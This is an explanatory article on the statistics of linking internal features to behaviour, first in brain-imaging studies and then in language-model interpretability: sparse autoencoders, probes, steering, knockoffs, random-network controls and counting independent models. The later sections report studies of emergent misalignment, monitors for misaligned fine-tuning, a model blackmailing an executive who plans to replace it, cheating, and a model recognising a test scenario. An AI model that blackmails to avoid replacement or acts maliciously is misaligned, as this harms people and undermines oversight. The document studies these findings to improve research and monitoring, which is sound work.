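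White participants made up most of both samples, so Li and colleagues also trained models only on Black children from the ABCD Study. These models still predicted 18 of 36 measures more accurately for white children, compared with 25 for models trained on an equal number of white children. Recruiting more Black participants would therefore help but probably not close the gap. Greene and colleagues caution that race here stands in for unmeasured circumstances and is not a biological cause. The tests themselves may also be biased.

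The direction of the errors matters too. In the ABCD data, predicted cognitive scores tended to be too low for Black children relative to white children, and predicted rule-breaking too high. A correlation calculated within each group can't reveal these shifts.

### Who volunteers for a scan

Recruitment can also bias a sample. UK Biobank relies on volunteers, and people who volunteer for health research tend to be healthier and better off. Its imaging sample was also 95% white. If few people with severe depression take part, correlations with depression will be weaker in the sample than in the population.

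Volunteering can even create a correlation between unrelated measures. In a hypothetical example, a brain connection is unrelated to depressive symptoms, but willingness to take part correlates at 0.2 with the connection and at −0.3 with symptoms. If the most willing 5% of those invited take part, the connection and the symptoms will correlate at about 0.05 among the participants. In 32,572 people, that is about ten standard errors from zero. The real correlations with willingness are hard to estimate because researchers have no scans of the people who declined.

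Giving more weight to participants from underrepresented groups can reduce this bias, but only for characteristics that researchers have measured in both the sample and the population. The ABCD Study recruited mostly through schools to get a more representative sample. Even so, it includes too few very poor families and too many parents with a bachelor's degree, according to *Childhood obesity’s effect on cognition and brain connectivity worsens*.

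### Checks for a published result

If a confound correlates equally with both measures, it can completely explain the correlation between them when each of its own correlations is the square root of the reported one. To explain a correlation of 0.06, it would have to correlate at about 0.24 with each measure, which is plausible for family income or head motion. Explaining a correlation of 0.39 would take about 0.62 with each, which few single confounds would reach, although several together might.

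The table lists questions to ask of the paper itself.

| Question | Reason for concern |
|---|---|
| Does the association hold when researchers use only images with little movement? | The paper adjusts only for average movement |
| How do the excluded participants differ from the rest? | They had more symptoms, or the paper doesn't compare them |
| What is the result with and without each adjustment? | The paper gives only one version |
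| Why did the researchers adjust for each factor? | The brain measure or the phenotype could itself affect one of the factors |
| How well does the model predict income, age or head motion? | It predicts one of them better than the phenotype |
| How large are the errors within each social group? | The paper reports only overall accuracy |
| How did people come to take part? | Both the brain measure and the phenotype could affect who volunteers |

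## Whether links between a language model's features and its dispositions are as fragile

Researchers who study language models do something similar to a BWAS. They record a model's internal activity, look for features that accompany a behavior such as flattery or deception, and hope to use those features to detect or prevent it. They have thousands of candidate features and usually only a few models, so they can mistake chance correlations for real links, as brain researchers have. But they can also run experiments on models that nobody can run on a human brain.

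### Features, probes and steering

A language model converts text into numbers and passes them through a series of layers to predict the next word. At each layer, a long list of numbers, called activations, represents the text so far. A feature is a direction or unit in these activations that researchers take to represent a concept or trait. To read a direction, they multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add the results, which gives the feature one value per word.

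Single units are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these concepts. It is an additional network that converts the activations h into thousands of feature values z, nearly all of them zero for any given word, and then rebuilds the activations from those values:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The W and b terms are learned weights, and σ sets most values to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. In the basic design, training minimizes the rebuilding error plus a penalty for having many active features:

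loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × penalty(z)

Other designs keep only the k largest values. Nothing in the loss refers to concepts, so researchers work out what a feature represents after training, usually from the texts that activate it most.

To build a probe, researchers label examples of a concept, such as true and false statements, and train a simple model to predict the label from the language model's activations. A disposition is a stable tendency in a language model's behavior, measured over many prompts, such as how often it agrees with users who are wrong. Steering means adding a feature's direction to the activations while the language model is writing, to see whether its behavior changes.

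*From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) combined these methods to study personality. The researchers looked for autoencoder features that distinguished responses high in a trait from responses low in it, in matched situations. Their extraversion feature's activation score was 429 for the high responses and 110 for the low ones, and 446 and 148 after the responses were paraphrased. They then used such features for steering. The results on paraphrased responses make it less likely that the feature merely reacts to particular wording, but they can't show whether other models have a similar feature.

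### Which unit corresponds to a person

Each dot in a BWAS scatter plot is one person. In a study of language models, a dot could be a prompt, a training run, a fine-tuned variant or a separately built model, and the choice determines what a correlation can show.

Prompts are the cheapest unit, but thousands of prompts to one model support claims only about that model. If researchers put m prompts to each of k models, the uncertainty in the average behavior is:

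variance of the average = (variance between models) / k + (variance between answers) / (k × m)

Suppose models give flattering answers to 30% of prompts on average, and this rate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between models. Researchers who put 10,000 prompts to one model can estimate its rate to within about one point. But if they use that rate to estimate the average for all models, the standard error is 10 points, and giving the same model more prompts won't reduce it. Putting 1,000 prompts to each of ten models takes the same number of answers and lowers the standard error to 3.2 points.

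*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends basing the sample size on the number of statistically independent units. It also warns that a model's answers vary much less than people's do, so the usual power formula can greatly overstate a study's power.

The correlation between a feature and a behavior across prompts can also differ from the correlation across models. A feature may be active whenever one model gives flattering answers, even if models with higher average activity in that feature are no more prone to flattery. Similarly, vocabulary and gray matter were related differently across children than within one child over time.

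Training runs are a closer match to people. Developers can train a model several times on the same data with a different random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released ten runs at each of five model sizes, the largest with 410 million parameters (learned weights). Average accuracy was similar across runs, apart from two outliers at the largest size, but the runs often answered the same questions differently. Their agreement on multiple-choice questions was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Scores on gender bias tests varied widely, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute to unreliable tests rather than real differences. A correlation across such runs applies only to one way of building a model, and collections like this are rare. Most of the others the paper lists contain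 10 to 25 runs, and one is not public.

Fine-tuned variants are more plentiful. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further to change how it behaves, for example to make it follow instructions. Variants of one model are related, like siblings, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated models.

The closest study so far to a BWAS in language models used few independent models. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, gave models the answers of 272 Taiwanese students to one questionnaire and had them predict each student's answers to six others. The larger models exaggerated the correlations between traits. Across 14 variants, the exaggeration tended to be greater in models whose internal directions for the traits were arranged more like the human correlations (r = 0.68, 95% interval 0.19 to 0.87). But the variants are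 seven pairs from only two families, and each pair is a base model and its instruction-following version. If each pair provided no more information than a single model, the interval would run from about −0.15 to 0.95. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the variants are not independent.

Separately built models best support claims about language models in general, and there are few of them. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) collected 74.9 million ratings from ten models, which judged more than 100,000 words on 14 scales such as morality and arousal. The models' shared judgments of the words accounted for 32.1% of the variance in ratings. Another 16.9% came from stable differences in how particular models rated particular words, and the rest from noise and general habits, such as always rating high. This is a careful way to measure dispositions, because scores on ordinary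 personality tests shift with prompt wording and option order. But anyone relating these differences to the models' internal features has only ten data points, so a correlation must be at least 0.63 to be significant at p < 0.05, even when testing only one feature.

Researchers can struggle to get as many models as they planned. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) preregistered 23 saved versions of models from six families, which would have given its two main tests more than 95% power. With the smaller number first analyzed, one of these tests would have missed the effect it was designed to detect about 27% of the time, or 46% at the strictest corrected threshold. That test found no sign that later training selectively increases made-up citations, and the paper describes this null result as uninformative.

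### How models differ from people as research subjects

| | People in a BWAS | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring activity | Indirect, with noise from head motion and the scanner | Exact, in every part of the model |
| Repeating the measurement | Expensive, and the person's state changes | Cheap, and the same input gives the same activity |
| Altering activity | Imprecise and rarely practical | Researchers can change any value and run the prompt again |
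| Number available | Tens of thousands | 10 to 23 in most of the studies above |
| Independence | Mostly unrelated people | Overlapping training data, often a common ancestor |
| Matching features | One map of brain regions fits everyone roughly | Each model arranges its activity differently |
| Likely confounds | Family income, age, head motion | Model size, training data, developer |

Rerunning a prompt gives the same activations apart from tiny rounding differences, so noise in measuring them can't weaken correlations as it does with a six-minute brain scan. The correlations can still be affected by the choice of prompts and the reliability of the behavioral test.

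Language models lack a common map, a problem that brain researchers have largely avoided. A connection between two brain regions means roughly the same thing in every child, but feature 525 in one model doesn't correspond to feature 525 in another, and the models may have different numbers of activations. Hsu and colleagues got around this by extracting directions for the same 16 traits in every model and measuring how similar the directions within each model were to one another. This gives a 16-by-16 table for each model, whatever the model's size. Researchers who reduce each model to one number also avoid testing thousands of features, but they have to decide in advance how to calculate that number, including which layer to use.

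### The best of 16,384 features

Suppose a researcher has 20 fine-tuned variants of one model, similar enough that a single autoencoder with 16,384 features works for all of them. The researcher measures how often each variant gives flattering answers and correlates this with the average value of each feature. Even if no feature is related to flattery, and the features and the variants are all independent, the strongest correlation will be about 0.78.

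To see why, let p(c) be the chance that one unrelated feature has a correlation stronger than c, ignoring sign. The chance that none of the features exceeds c is:

(1 − p(c))^16,384

This equals one half when p(c) is about 0.00004. With 20 models, that corresponds to a correlation of 0.78, so the best feature's correlation exceeds 0.78 in half of all such searches. The table gives the result for other numbers of models. Its last two columns apply the Bonferroni correction for 16,384 tests at p < 0.05.

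| Models | Typical best r by chance | Smallest significant r | True r that gives 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

For comparison, the best of 77,421 unrelated and independent brain connections in 3,928 children would reach only about 0.07.

It is unrealistic to assume that either the features or the models are independent. Correlated features amount to fewer tests, which lowers the strongest correlation expected by chance. If the 16,384 features were equivalent to 1,000 independent ones, that correlation would still be about 0.69. Related models amount to a smaller sample, which raises it. If the 20 variants were ten pairs of near-duplicates, the row for ten models would apply, where chance typically produces a correlation of 0.94.

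Correcting for the number of features tested prevents most false findings, but with 20 models it also hides any true correlation that isn't close to perfect. A researcher who names one feature in advance needs no correction, and 20 independent models then give 80% power to detect a true correlation of about 0.59. Searching in one set of models and testing only the strongest feature in another also avoids the correction, but few researchers have a second set.

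### Filtering features with knockoffs

Within a single model, researchers can use thousands of texts as data points, so correcting for multiple tests hides far fewer real links. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used a method called knockoffs to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. The Bonferroni correction is stricter because it limits the chance of even one false finding.

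The model was Pythia-70M, a small language model, which processed 4,096 sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of the autoencoder's 32,768 features and generated a fake copy, or knockoff, of each. The copies correlate with each other and with the real features much as the real features do, but they contain no additional information about the labels. A regression then predicted the labels from all 1,024 variables, and each real feature got a score:

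W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

A useless feature is as likely to score below zero as above it, so the number of strongly negative scores indicates how many strongly positive ones are due to luck. The method picks the lowest cutoff t that satisfies:

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.10

The cutoff was 0.158, and 129 features passed. At most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower, because otherwise the ratio would have exceeded 10%.

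Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features carry information about sentiment and three-quarters do not. The claim about the three-quarters is too strong, because a feature can also fail the test when the sample is too small or when another feature carries the same information. The guarantee is only approximate, because it requires knowing how the feature values are distributed. The knockoffs assume a bell curve, but autoencoder features are zero most of the time. The labels describe the reviews, so the result is about how one small model represents text, not how models tend to behave.

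More work on such corrections would be useful. A 2026 review, *High-Dimensional Statistics*, still lists methods for testing thousands of neurons at once as something statisticians could develop.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons, so it found voxels that seemed to respond to the emotional content. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, since revised) repeats the exercise with BERT, an older language model, after replacing its learned weights with random numbers.

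The random network processed 300 sentences from film reviews. The researchers averaged its activity over each sentence, reduced it to principal components, and correlated every component in every layer with whether the review was positive. Some correlations were significant at p < 0.05. A probe trained on the random activity also predicted sentiment better than chance in cross-validation.

Correcting for multiple tests would probably remove the individual correlations, which were weak, but it would not explain why the probe succeeded. The probe probably succeeded because even a random network responds differently to different words, so a probe can learn which patterns go with words like "wonderful" and "dreadful". The network passes on this information from the text without adding to it.

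The paper separates four ways in which an explanation of a model can fail. The examples in the table apply them to flattery.

| Failure | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The best of thousands of features correlates with flattery by luck | More data, correction for multiple tests, repeated runs |
| Misspecification | Researchers look for one direction, but flattery involves several | Reporting how much behavior the explanation leaves unexplained |
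| Non-identifiability | Two different sets of features explain flattery equally well | Experiments that tell the explanations apart |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe can detect flattery, and researchers conclude that the model uses that information | Comparison with random networks, and more modest claims |

Correction for multiple tests addresses only part of estimation error. The paper describes non-identifiability as the most fundamental problem, because more data doesn't solve it. In its example, a tiny network has an input X that is either 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Explanations that use only A, only B, or both all predict every output correctly. More inputs can't settle which explanation is right, and neither can a preference for simplicity, since A and B are interchangeable. Researchers can test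 the explanations by changing the units directly. If they force A to 0 while the input is 1, the output stays at 1, which contradicts the explanation based on A alone. Forcing B to 0 instead rules out the explanation based on B alone.

Brain researchers met a similar ambiguity when models built from separate groups of connections predicted executive function about equally well.

### Random networks as a control

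The paper recommends running the whole analysis on randomized versions of the network as well. If B is the number of random networks, the p-value is:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. The researchers tested three published types of probe in this way.

Probes of every layer of the trained BERT predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film reviews far better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks. In the third test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activity of Pythia-160M. The random versions of this model kept the trained word representations that feed into the first layer, which alone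 accounted for about 45% of the variance in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's last layers were clearly better than the random ones.

Some results do pass the control, which measures how much the trained layers add to the information already in the words. A failed test shows only that training hasn't made the information easier to read from a layer, which may still contain it.

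Testing each of 16,384 features separately against random networks would require more than 300,000 random networks to reach the Bonferroni threshold. Comparing the best feature in the real model with the best feature in each random network requires far fewer, because every random network goes through the same search. This controls for selection among features within a model but doesn't make up for having few models.

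Autoencoders need such controls too. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders in which they fixed some of the weights at random values or kept them close to their random starting point. These did nearly as well as normal autoencoders on standard tests:

| Test | Normal autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |
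| How well descriptions of features predict their activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs found only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all among the most common, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations. The fourth design, TopK, found 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK found nearly all of them and the other three designs found almost none.

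A clear description and a successful edit are weaker evidence for a feature than they appear, since partly random features can have both. But these results do not prove that autoencoder features are meaningless. The partly random autoencoders still learned their remaining weights, and real activations may not resemble the artificial ones.

*Position* (2026) audits the causal claims in ten well-known interpretability papers and argues that researchers should disclose the assumptions under which their evidence supports only one explanation.

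### Features that change when training is repeated

Autoencoders start from random weights, and different starting weights can produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same activity of Pythia-160M, in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired each feature with its closest counterpart in the other autoencoder and counted it as shared if the two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, both in the weights that detect the feature and in those that reconstruct the activity from it. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

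Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. For an autoencoder with about 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, on average about 35% of each one's features appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared features had clear interpretations, so being interpretable doesn't guarantee that a feature will reappear. An older autoencoder design was more stable.

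Suppose a researcher links flattery to one feature of the first Pythia autoencoder. If that feature is typical, another laboratory that retrains the autoencoder has a 42% chance of finding it again. A failure to find it would come entirely from the measuring instrument, the autoencoder, because the language model hasn't changed.

More training data makes features more reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on different amounts of data and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). For one autoencoder design on the model Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that strictly matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Autoencoders trained on less data often rebuilt the model's activity almost as well as the reference did, so researchers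 can't infer from an accurate reconstruction that they have found the same features.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features were more stable. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. On average, a feature reappeared in another autoencoder about 75% of the time. Most features recurred in nearly every run, but a smaller group recurred in almost none. The average may be higher because of the different model, the smaller autoencoders and a looser rule for matching features.

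The unstable features also mattered less. Removing them barely affected the rebuilt activity or GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for their lower activity. Unstable features more often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while stable features more often represented phrases and broader meanings. A feature for flattery might therefore be more stable than average, but researchers would need to check.

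Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs together occupy much the same subspace, or limited set of directions, but that each autoencoder divides it into features differently. Researchers could therefore test whether a disposition is related to the whole subspace. A link with the whole subspace should replicate better than a link with any single feature in it.

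### What steering adds

Steering can give researchers causal evidence, which a BWAS can't. If adding a direction makes a model's answers more flattering, subtracting it makes them less so, and random directions of the same length do neither, then the direction affects flattery in that model. Researchers don't need to test other models to conclude this, just as brain stimulation in one person can show an effect in that person. The comparison with random directions matters because the partly random autoencoders were as good for editing as the normal ones.

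A successful steering experiment doesn't show that the model normally relies on the feature, as Hsu and colleagues note about their own results. A failed experiment is also hard to interpret, because other parts of a model can compensate for a component that researchers have switched off. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work that found this compensation.

A claim that a feature affects flattery in one particular model can therefore be much more secure than a typical brain-wide association, provided that researchers test it on new prompts and against random controls. But the strength of a claim that models with more of this feature are more prone to flattery depends on the number of independent models, so a study of 20 models is limited in much the same way as a brain study of 20 people.

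The true correlations might still differ in size from those in brains. Because it had thousands of people, the 2022 study could show that most brain-wide associations are tiny, but no published study seems to have measured the distribution of effect sizes across many language models. Correlations may be larger in models because researchers can read a model's activity without error, and because fine-tuning can shift a disposition far more than people ordinarily differ from one another. But if a disposition depends on thousands of features that each contribute a little, every correlation will be small even if the measurement is exact.

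Existing collections of models are too small to settle the question. Among 20 unrelated models, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.23, so a typical effect of 0.1 or even 0.2 would be hard to distinguish from chance. Pooling all 50 PolyPythias runs would lower this standard deviation to about 0.14, but the runs span five model sizes, and size could affect both the features and the behavior.

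## Checking published correlations between features and dispositions

Three recent studies report strong links between a language model's internal features and its behavior. Two of them are about emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. One autoencoder feature, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, separated all the misaligned copies from all the well-behaved ones. It responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters.

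In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) followed four smaller models through fine-tuning. At regular intervals, they measured how far each model had moved along seven internal directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, and predicted its rate of misaligned answers. The predictions correctly classified 98.1% of 468 saved versions as dangerous or safe.

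In the third study, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic extracted directions for 171 emotion words from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared activation along these directions with the model's preferences among 64 activities. The correlation was 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile".

| | Wang and colleagues | Nghiem and colleagues | Sofroniew and colleagues |
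|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Fine-tuned copy of a model | Saved version of a model during fine-tuning | Activity, prompt or emotion within one model |
| Separately built models | One in the main analysis | Four | One |
| Score for the behavior | GPT-4o grades answers to 44 prompts, and researchers check samples by hand | GPT-4o grades answers, and a second AI judge repeats the grading | The model's choices between activities, and its rate of blackmail or cheating in tests |
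| Choice of feature | Ten out of 2.1 million | Seven directions named in advance | 171 emotion words |
| Test on new models | More copies of GPT-4o | New training data, then two larger models | No separately built model |
| Steering | Raises and lowers misalignment | Used only to choose which layer to measure | Changes preferences, blackmail and cheating |

### Counting independent models

Suppose a paper reports a correlation of 0.8 across 24 models. Fisher's transformation turns 0.8 into 1.099, with a standard error of 1/√21 if the models are independent. The 95% interval is then 1.099 ± 0.428, which converts back to correlations of 0.59 to 0.91.

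If the 24 models are eight families of three near-identical variants, the standard error is 1/√5 and the interval runs from 0.22 to 0.96. The true correlation could then be anywhere from weak to almost perfect.

Relatives usually resemble each other without being identical. For families of equal size, a rough formula for the effective number of models is:

effective n ≈ n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ_f × ρ_b)

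Here m is the number of variants per family. The two ρ terms are intraclass correlations, which measure how similar variants in the same family are in the feature and in the behavior. If both are 0.7, 24 models in eight families give about as much information as 12 independent ones, and the interval is 0.42 to 0.94. The formula is most accurate for weak correlations.

Nghiem and colleagues had 468 saved versions from only 36 training runs, so they calculated intervals by resampling whole runs. One method they tested for comparison used a persona vector, the difference between a model's average activity when it displays a trait and when it doesn't. A monitor based on a vector for "evil" gave false alarms on 64 of the 251 safe versions (25.5%). If the versions were independent, the 95% interval would be about 20% to 31%. Resampling whole runs gave an interval of 12% to 42%, nearly three times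 as wide. About 32 independent versions, close to the number of runs, would give an interval that wide.

The runs are not independent either, because they are three repetitions of each combination of four models and three datasets. All 24 runs that became dangerous used one of two datasets of harmful advice, while the third dataset, of number sequences, never produced enough misalignment to count as dangerous. A monitor that only detected training on advice would therefore have sorted the finished runs correctly.

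A further experiment makes that explanation less likely. The researchers fine-tuned the same four models on dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Training on harmless answers moved one model 72% as far along the seven directions as training on dangerous answers did, but only the dangerous answers pushed misalignment above the 6% threshold. The monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous versions and gave false alarms on 0.9% of the safe ones.

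The Anthropic preference correlations have a similar problem, with activities instead of models. The 64 activities fall into eight categories, such as helpful, social and unsafe. If all 64 are independent, the interval around −0.74 is −0.83 to −0.60. If activities in the same category are interchangeable, it is −0.95 to −0.07. The number of independent activities also affects how much weight the result deserves after a search through 171 emotions. The strongest of 171 unrelated and independent emotions would typically correlate at about 0.35 by chance with 64 independent activities, and at about 0.88 with eight. The right answer lies between these extremes, and calculating the correlation within each category would help to locate it.

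The blackmail test has even fewer data points. In it, the model acts as a company's email assistant and learns that an executive is about to restrict or replace it and that he is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues ran six versions of the prompt 50 times each and found that the "desperate" direction was more active on prompts that led to more blackmail. Activity on a prompt is the same in all 50 runs, so this comparison has six data points, not 300. With six data points, a correlation must reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant.

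### Features that fail in the next model

Wang and colleagues searched far more features than the other two groups. They ranked 2.1 million by their average increase in nine misaligned models, kept the top 1,000, and used steering to narrow these down to ten. After a search that large, it is weak evidence that a feature perfectly separates misaligned from well-behaved models. With nine models of each kind, about 43 of 2.1 million independent features unrelated to misalignment would rank every misaligned model above every well-behaved one by chance.

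Their result is better than this calculation suggests, because they selected features for large increases and for their effects in steering, not for perfect separation. The toxic persona feature was also active in models trained on subtly incorrect advice, which were not used in the ranking. But these models were also copies of GPT-4o, measured with the same autoencoder. The evidence therefore supports a claim about how GPT-4o responds to this kind of fine-tuning, and researchers would need to test other models to learn whether they have such a feature.

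Nghiem and colleagues avoided the search by choosing their seven alignment-related directions in advance. Their best monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous versions. The miss rate was 36.9% with seven unrelated concepts, such as humor and formality, and 43.9% with random directions, so the alignment-related directions carry information that arbitrary ones don't.

However, the monitor did not transfer reliably to new models. The researchers had calibrated it separately for each of the four models. When they applied it without recalibration to two larger ones, it worked well on Phi-4 but missed every dangerous version of Qwen 14B. A simpler linear version missed 34.5%. After they recalibrated the monitor on Qwen's training runs, it missed 16.4%.

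One likely reason is that the models use the seven directions differently. The researchers ranked the traits in each model by their importance for prediction, and the median correlation between two models' rankings was 0.04, so a trait's rank in one model usually did little to predict its rank in another.

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar difference for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth. Gemma-3-12B represents agreement with false facts and agreement with opinions in much the same way, while Llama-3.1-8B represents them more separately. A single sycophancy direction might therefore work for both kinds in Gemma but only one in Llama.

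### What the judges score

In most of these studies, another language model reads the answers and scores the trait. Nghiem and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grade the answers again. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.92, and they agreed on whether each of the 36 runs was dangerous. If their errors are independent, this much disagreement would weaken a correlation by only about 4%. But the judges could also agree because they share a bias, such as treating a rude tone as malice. Comparing their scores with a sample of human ratings can reveal such a bias.

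The judge should also be independent of the models it scores. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits in two models and used one of them as the judge. It compared this judge with an outside one on answers from a third model and found similar patterns, but for only three of the traits.

Garbled text can also get a high trait score. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found that judges could rate a model trained too hard to be playful as very playful even when its answers no longer made sense, so it recommends reporting coherence together with the trait score. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people, misalignment and incoherence rose together, and among sufficiently coherent models less than 1% of answers were misaligned. Without a coherence check, a feature associated with incoherence could be mistaken for one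 associated with misalignment.

A narrow definition can also hide bad behavior. When Sofroniew and colleagues strongly suppressed the "calm" direction, the model often told the whole company about the affair instead of threatening the executive. This did not count as blackmail, so the measured blackmail rate could fall while the model's behavior got worse.

### Why fine-tuning produces large correlations

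Fine-tuning a model on a single trait can create much larger differences than ordinary training creates between models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after narrow fine-tuning in 33 cases. The fine-tuning left traces so strong that an automated investigator could identify the purpose of the training from the model's activity on unrelated text. These traces overpowered those of ordinary chat training, which uses more varied data and should leave weaker, more scattered traces.

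Widely spread values strengthen a correlation, as they do when brain researchers scan only people with extreme scores. Suppose a feature and flattery correlate at 0.22 among ordinary models, and fine-tuning makes the feature's values six times as spread out. If the same straight line still relates the two, with the same scatter around it, the correlation among the fine-tuned models is:

0.22 × 6 / √(1 − 0.22² + 0.22² × 6²) ≈ 0.80

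Ten independent fine-tuned models would then be enough to detect the link with 80% power, but it would take about 160 ordinary models. A correlation of 0.8 in fine-tuned models is therefore compatible with a weak correlation among the models that companies release. The factor of six is only an illustration, and researchers could replace it with a measured value by reporting how much the feature varies among ordinary models.

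The relationship may also change with the method of training. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, strengthened 24 traits one at a time in three models and recorded what happened to the other 23. The side effects of fine-tuning on examples were similar across models, with a rank correlation of 0.71. They were less similar to the side effects of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for showing the trait, with a correlation of 0.42. A link that researchers find in models fine-tuned on examples may therefore not hold in models that acquired the trait in another way.

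These side effects can also be confounds. Training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests, and models that learned to claim sentience often became more power-seeking. A feature that rises during cooperation training could be related to either cooperation or compliance. Hunter and colleagues also found changes that didn't depend on the target trait, which they call drift. In one model, drift moved behavior back toward how the model behaved before it learned to act as an assistant.

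If every kind of fine-tuning changes both a feature and a behavior, the two will correlate across a mix of original and fine-tuned models even if neither affects the other. The best protection is to compare dangerous with harmless fine-tuning, as in the extreme sports experiment.

### What a successful intervention leaves open

When Wang and colleagues added the toxic persona direction, the original GPT-4o gave misaligned answers, and when they subtracted it, the misaligned copies behaved better. They limited how strongly they added or subtracted the direction so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

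The Anthropic results are similarly strong. In one scenario, the model blackmailed someone in 22% of runs without steering, 72% with the "desperate" direction added and none with it subtracted. If each condition had 50 runs, the 95% intervals for the first two would be about 13% to 35% and 58% to 83%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers had to use an earlier version of the model because the released one recognized the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone.

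Steering also changed preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities and converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. Adding "hostile" while the model read an activity lowered that activity's rating by an average of 303 points. On the usual chess scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would then win about 15%. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with the original correlation between the emotion and preference, so the original correlations are hard to dismiss as chance. The 0.85 figure is less certain than 35 data points would suggest, because the researchers chose emotions from across the range and many emotion words mean nearly the same thing.

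The feature that researchers add may not be the usual cause of the behavior. Blackmail also became more common when the researchers suppressed "calm" or "nervous", so a high blackmail rate alone isn't enough to tell which feature produced it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, meaning that several mechanisms are each enough to produce the behavior.

Subtracting a feature gives better evidence about the usual cause, because the behavior should decrease if it depends on that feature. But the behavior can also decrease for less specific reasons. Steering toward "happy" and toward "sad" both reduced blackmail, perhaps because either one disrupts whatever normally leads to it. A more specific test would be to take runs that end in blackmail, set only the "desperate" feature to the value it typically has in runs without blackmail, and check whether blackmail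 disappears while the rest of the model's behavior stays the same.

The same behavior can also have different internal causes in different situations. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three proposed kinds of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the model's answers identified the kind 57.8% of the time, but the model's activity from layer 14 onward separated the three perfectly. Some of that separation may reflect differences between the situations rather than the mechanisms. Still, a direction that controls one kind may have little effect on another, even if their answers are almost identical. Wang and colleagues likewise found that different features produced different mixtures of bad behavior, and that no single feature reproduced the mixture seen in any fine-tuned model.

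Even the direction is uncertain. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that many directions can have the same effect. For weak steering, the change in a model's output is approximately:

change in output ≈ α × J × v

Here v is the steering direction, α is its strength, and J is a table of how sensitive each output is to each activation. If a direction v₀ has no effect on the output (J × v₀ = 0), then v + v₀ works exactly as well as v. Infinitely many such combinations exist, so the output alone can't show which one the model normally uses.

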